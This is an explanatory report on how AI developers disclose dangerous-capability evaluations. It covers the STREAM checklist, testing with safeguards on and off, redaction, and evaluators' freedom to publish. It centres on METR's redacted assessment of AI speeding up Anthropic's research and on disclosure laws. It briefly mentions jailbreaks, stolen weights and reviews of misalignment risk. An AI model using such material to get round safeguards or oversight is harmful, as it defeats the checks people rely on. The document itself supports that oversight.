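| Test | The number and type of questions, the scoring method and how well graders agreed | Whether the score is accurate |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on and the elicitation techniques | Whether the model could do better |
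| Model's results | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Whether chance or the set-up explains the score |
| Comparison | The human participants, their recruitment and their scores, or another reference point | Whether the score is high |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the results that would refute it and any notable disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows |

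A test can change while keeping the same name. For o3, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a published test of laboratory protocols, into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but it also removed nearly all the benefit of guessing, which alone scores 25% when each question has four options. A reader who compared o3's result with older ProtocolQA scores without knowing about the change would therefore underestimate the model.

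STREAM's items on interpretation are the most demanding for a developer. They cover whether the developer wrote down in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong, what scores it expects from models in the near future, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. The time staff had is easy to report and quite revealing, since a company that got its results two days before launch had little time to act on them.

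The quality of reporting can vary within a single system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gave the limits for its biology tests but not for its test of AI research. STREAM's checklist doesn't include a test's miss rate, so a developer could satisfy every item and still leave readers unsure how often the test fails to detect a real ability.

Medicine had a similar problem with clinical trials, and its journals now use a reporting checklist called CONSORT. McCaslin and colleagues also mention that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A checklist lets readers notice an omission and ask about it, though it wouldn't stop a company from lying.

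Readers also need to know about the evaluator. McCaslin and colleagues describe a proposal by Staufer and colleagues (2025) for "audit cards", which record the context of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' computing resources, their access to data and who reviewed the work. This context matters for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could allow for it.

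### Results with and without safeguards

Some developers have tested a model only with its safeguards on. Bowen and colleagues (2025) object that this makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak, and they want companies to report results with safeguards on and off.

The score without safeguards shows what someone could do with stolen weights or a reliable jailbreak, while the score with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get. If a model solves 80% of a set of dangerous tasks without safeguards and 5% with them, its safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and the reader should look for evidence that they hold up. If another model solves 6% without safeguards and 5% with them, the safeguards hardly matter for those tasks. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if the developer publishes only the score with safeguards.

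A high refusal rate can also hide how well a model would do on the questions it refused. Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI did for Astra, gives an upper limit on the model's test score, but that limit can be far too high, since a model without safeguards would probably get some of the refused questions wrong. Testing a helpful-only version is more accurate.

### Reasons to withhold

In biology, published details can themselves be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish information hazards from attention hazards. A model's full answer to a question about a pathogen might be an information hazard, because somebody could use it. A report that a model is unusually helpful with one particular step might be an attention hazard, because an attacker could learn from it what to ask, even without the answer. Of the details STREAM requests, a sample question and response is the most likely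 to create one of these hazards.

Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may see them in training. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing only a few questions and no longer using them. If they publish ten questions from a 200-question test, they lose 5% of the questions. Readers can then see what the test is like, but they can't check the other 190 for errors.

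Trade secrets mostly concern how a company trains its models and how fast they are improving. This reason for redaction is harder for outsiders to assess, because a company has a commercial interest in secrecy whether or not it makes anyone safer. But protecting a trade secret can also improve safety. If a developer has found a much faster way to improve its models, publishing the method could help less careful competitors catch up.

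These reasons apply to a small part of what STREAM recommends reporting. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of runs, the error bars or the human participants' scores, and publishing them doesn't reveal any test questions. Token budgets may reveal a little about a company's methods, but AISI publishes its own. None of the three reasons seems to justify withholding the score that would have changed a release decision.

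### Sharing the details with fewer people

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM recommends giving it to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. The Frontier Model Forum proposes dividing reporting into tiers, so that the public gets a general account and smaller audiences get the sensitive details. Developers can also brief governments privately.

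A third party's statement is useful if it answers a specific question. If a reviewer writes "We read all 60 questions and agree that a novice would need to answer most of them," readers learn what the reviewer checked and concluded. They learn very little from "We reviewed the biology tests." Even with a specific statement, they have to trust the reviewer's competence and can't notice anything the reviewer missed.

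With tiered publication, the public can't tell whether the detailed version of a report supports the general one. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead, and only people who have read both versions can point this out. If they aren't allowed to comment publicly, the arrangement helps only them.

Private briefings have the same weakness, and the public may not even know that they took place. A government that learns of a dangerous ability this way can prepare for it without alarming anyone or informing attackers. But if it ignores the warning, voters who never heard about it can't hold the government responsible.

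### Who controls an evaluator's report

An outside evaluator can fill some of these gaps only if it is free to publish what it finds. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten models and finds serious problems in four, and the developers block three of the four critical reviews. Even if every published review is honest, readers will see one critical review out of seven and put the rate of serious problems at 14% instead of 40%.

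METR worked under several different arrangements in 2026.

| METR's work | Developer's rights over the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it | That OpenAI had this right |
| Anthropic's argument on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic could veto or redact it | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions |
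| Speed of AI development at Anthropic, 5 November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's right to veto publication can do harm even when the company doesn't use it, because evaluators may soften a draft that they know could be blocked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but that their conclusions stayed the same. Their statement is reassuring about this review, but it can't show whether evaluators in general soften drafts for this reason.

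In October, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of some of METR's work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, METR can describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified.

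METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far. Anthropic has two lower levels for other evaluators. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. The risk that bad news stays hidden is therefore greatest for the narrow reviews, but these include work on biology, where redaction is easiest to justify.

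### How fast was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

The November assessment in the table is the best example so far of what readers lose when a report is redacted. It assesses how much Anthropic's models are speeding up the development of their successors. If the speedup is large, dangerous abilities will arrive sooner and the company will have less time to build safeguards. Outsiders can't measure the speedup directly because most of the work happens inside the company.

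METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and did not think the section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

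Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, was able to use the published figure to estimate the effect on research. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every economic model he tried.

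A simple model shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose research output depends on code and other work, and multiplying only the code by *c* multiplies output by *c*^*a*, where *a* is code's share of the contribution to research, between 0 and 1. With eight times the code and a share of one third, output doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of that code is padding, the real increase is fourfold, and output grows to only about 1.6 times its original level. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and the debate could happen in public because Anthropic had published both the figure and its main weakness.

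### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with what METR found in the private one. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

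METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Roughly 2" would have told readers much more than "less than 2", which is also true of 1.2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

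The difference also affected a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have found this discrepancy from the public version alone.

Anthropic also estimated the speedup in its system cards that autumn. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for Haiku 5.5. METR also tested Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September. Such a test measures what one model can do, but evaluators need many months of records from inside a company to find out how fast its research is moving.

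### METR's assessment of November

METR's researchers worked on the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of their sources, which include scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because the company considered it too sensitive.

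METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year brings as much progress as about 23 months did at the old rate, with an interval from about 18 to 34 months.

METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range than this interval, which covers noise in the scores but not flaws in the index. METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.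 The earlier growth may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used for comparison, for example, the speedup would be 1.6 instead of 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, and everything else would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times the old one.

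Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

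METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It saw no evidence of significant ones, but it is not confident in this finding, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

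Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that a detailed account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

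That argument is stronger for training methods and algorithms than for the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted. The analysis might show a competitor which problems to solve first, but governments and the public need it to judge whether progress will speed up further. Withholding it therefore deprives readers of more than withholding a training technique would.

Work of this kind does not always need heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could say that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. But that report examined the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, and the speed of a company's research is much closer to a trade secret.

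### What a reader may conclude

The best-supported conclusion is that benchmark progress at Anthropic sped up. Even the low end of METR's interval is 50% above the old rate, and the method is simple enough to describe in public. But readers can't reproduce the result, because the acceleration is clear only when METR includes unreleased models, which outsiders can't test without Anthropic's permission. Mowshowitz points out that progress across the released models alone could look steady except for a single jump with Claude Mythos.

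There is less public evidence that AI caused most of the speedup, and less still that no bottleneck is in sight, so readers mostly have to take METR's word for both claims. How much its endorsement should change a reader's mind depends on how reliable its judgement is. A reader might initially give a claim a 30% chance of being true. If METR would endorse a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, its endorsement raises that chance to 79%. If METR's judgement is much less reliable, at 60% and 40%, the chance rises only to 39%. A reader who could see the evidence could judge the claim directly and would have less need to know how reliable METR is.

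There are some reasons to trust METR here. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking to confirm one. METR takes no payment from developers, and its *Updates* page says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on developers for access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that METR's researchers disagreed somewhat, although the group as a whole believed that the rate of improvement had doubled.

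McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is only weak confirmation, because he was looking at the same data. It is also unclear which conclusion would have served Anthropic's interests. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may attract investors, but it was also calling for the industry to slow down and had reason to worry about new regulation.

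METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A reader who treats every redaction as further proof of acceleration is therefore going too far. The hidden evidence may still be stronger than the public evidence. Mowshowitz reads the report that way and thinks METR is implying that it has a better case than it is allowed to make.

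### Was it worth publishing in this form?

Without the assessment, readers would have had only Anthropic's own figures: the August statement that the speedup was not yet twofold, and the estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in its system cards. They would not have known that the private August report was less definite, or that an outside group thought an early-warning threshold might already have been crossed. The assessment also gave them an interval for the main figure and described what was missing. The redactions kept most of the technical detail from competitors, so the assessment probably did little to speed them up. On balance, publishing it was clearly better than withholding it.

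It was also much less useful than it could have been. Cotra (2026) had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make structured claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors apply rules that other people can read. METR had to decide what counted as good evidence as it went along, and because most of that evidence is hidden, other researchers can't tell whether they would have decided the same way.

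Anthropic could address McCandlish's concern about competitors without permanent or complete secrecy. It could let a second independent group read the full report and state, for each main conclusion, whether the evidence supports it. This would apply STREAM's suggestion for hazardous biology to trade secrets. Anthropic could also publish the redacted evidence after a year, when much of it would be less useful to competitors but would still help readers judge METR's methods. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then act on it, though the public would still depend on what they chose to reveal.

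### What the law requires

California requires large AI developers to publish some information. In September 2025, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* described the state's bill as a transparency measure that would require these developers to publish model cards and safety policies, and would strengthen whistleblower protections. Legislators had just removed a requirement for outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill later that month, and it took effect in January 2026.

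The law requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A summary could meet this requirement while omitting most of the details recommended in STREAM, such as the number of runs or the elicitation techniques. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

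The duty to publish applies when a developer releases a model to others. For models it uses only internally, the developer sends summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments to a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services. The duty to publish therefore mostly doesn't cover the unreleased models behind METR's estimate, even though they supplied the clearest evidence of acceleration.

European Union rules also give regulators more information than the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send a full report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. New York's RAISE Act, whose publication duties are broadly similar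 to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Laws like these make it harder for a developer to publish nothing, but they do less to help readers check whether a published report is accurate. Transformer noted that, without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety policy under SB 53 would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. It also expected published policies to help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, which could lead developers to take their promises more seriously or to promise less.
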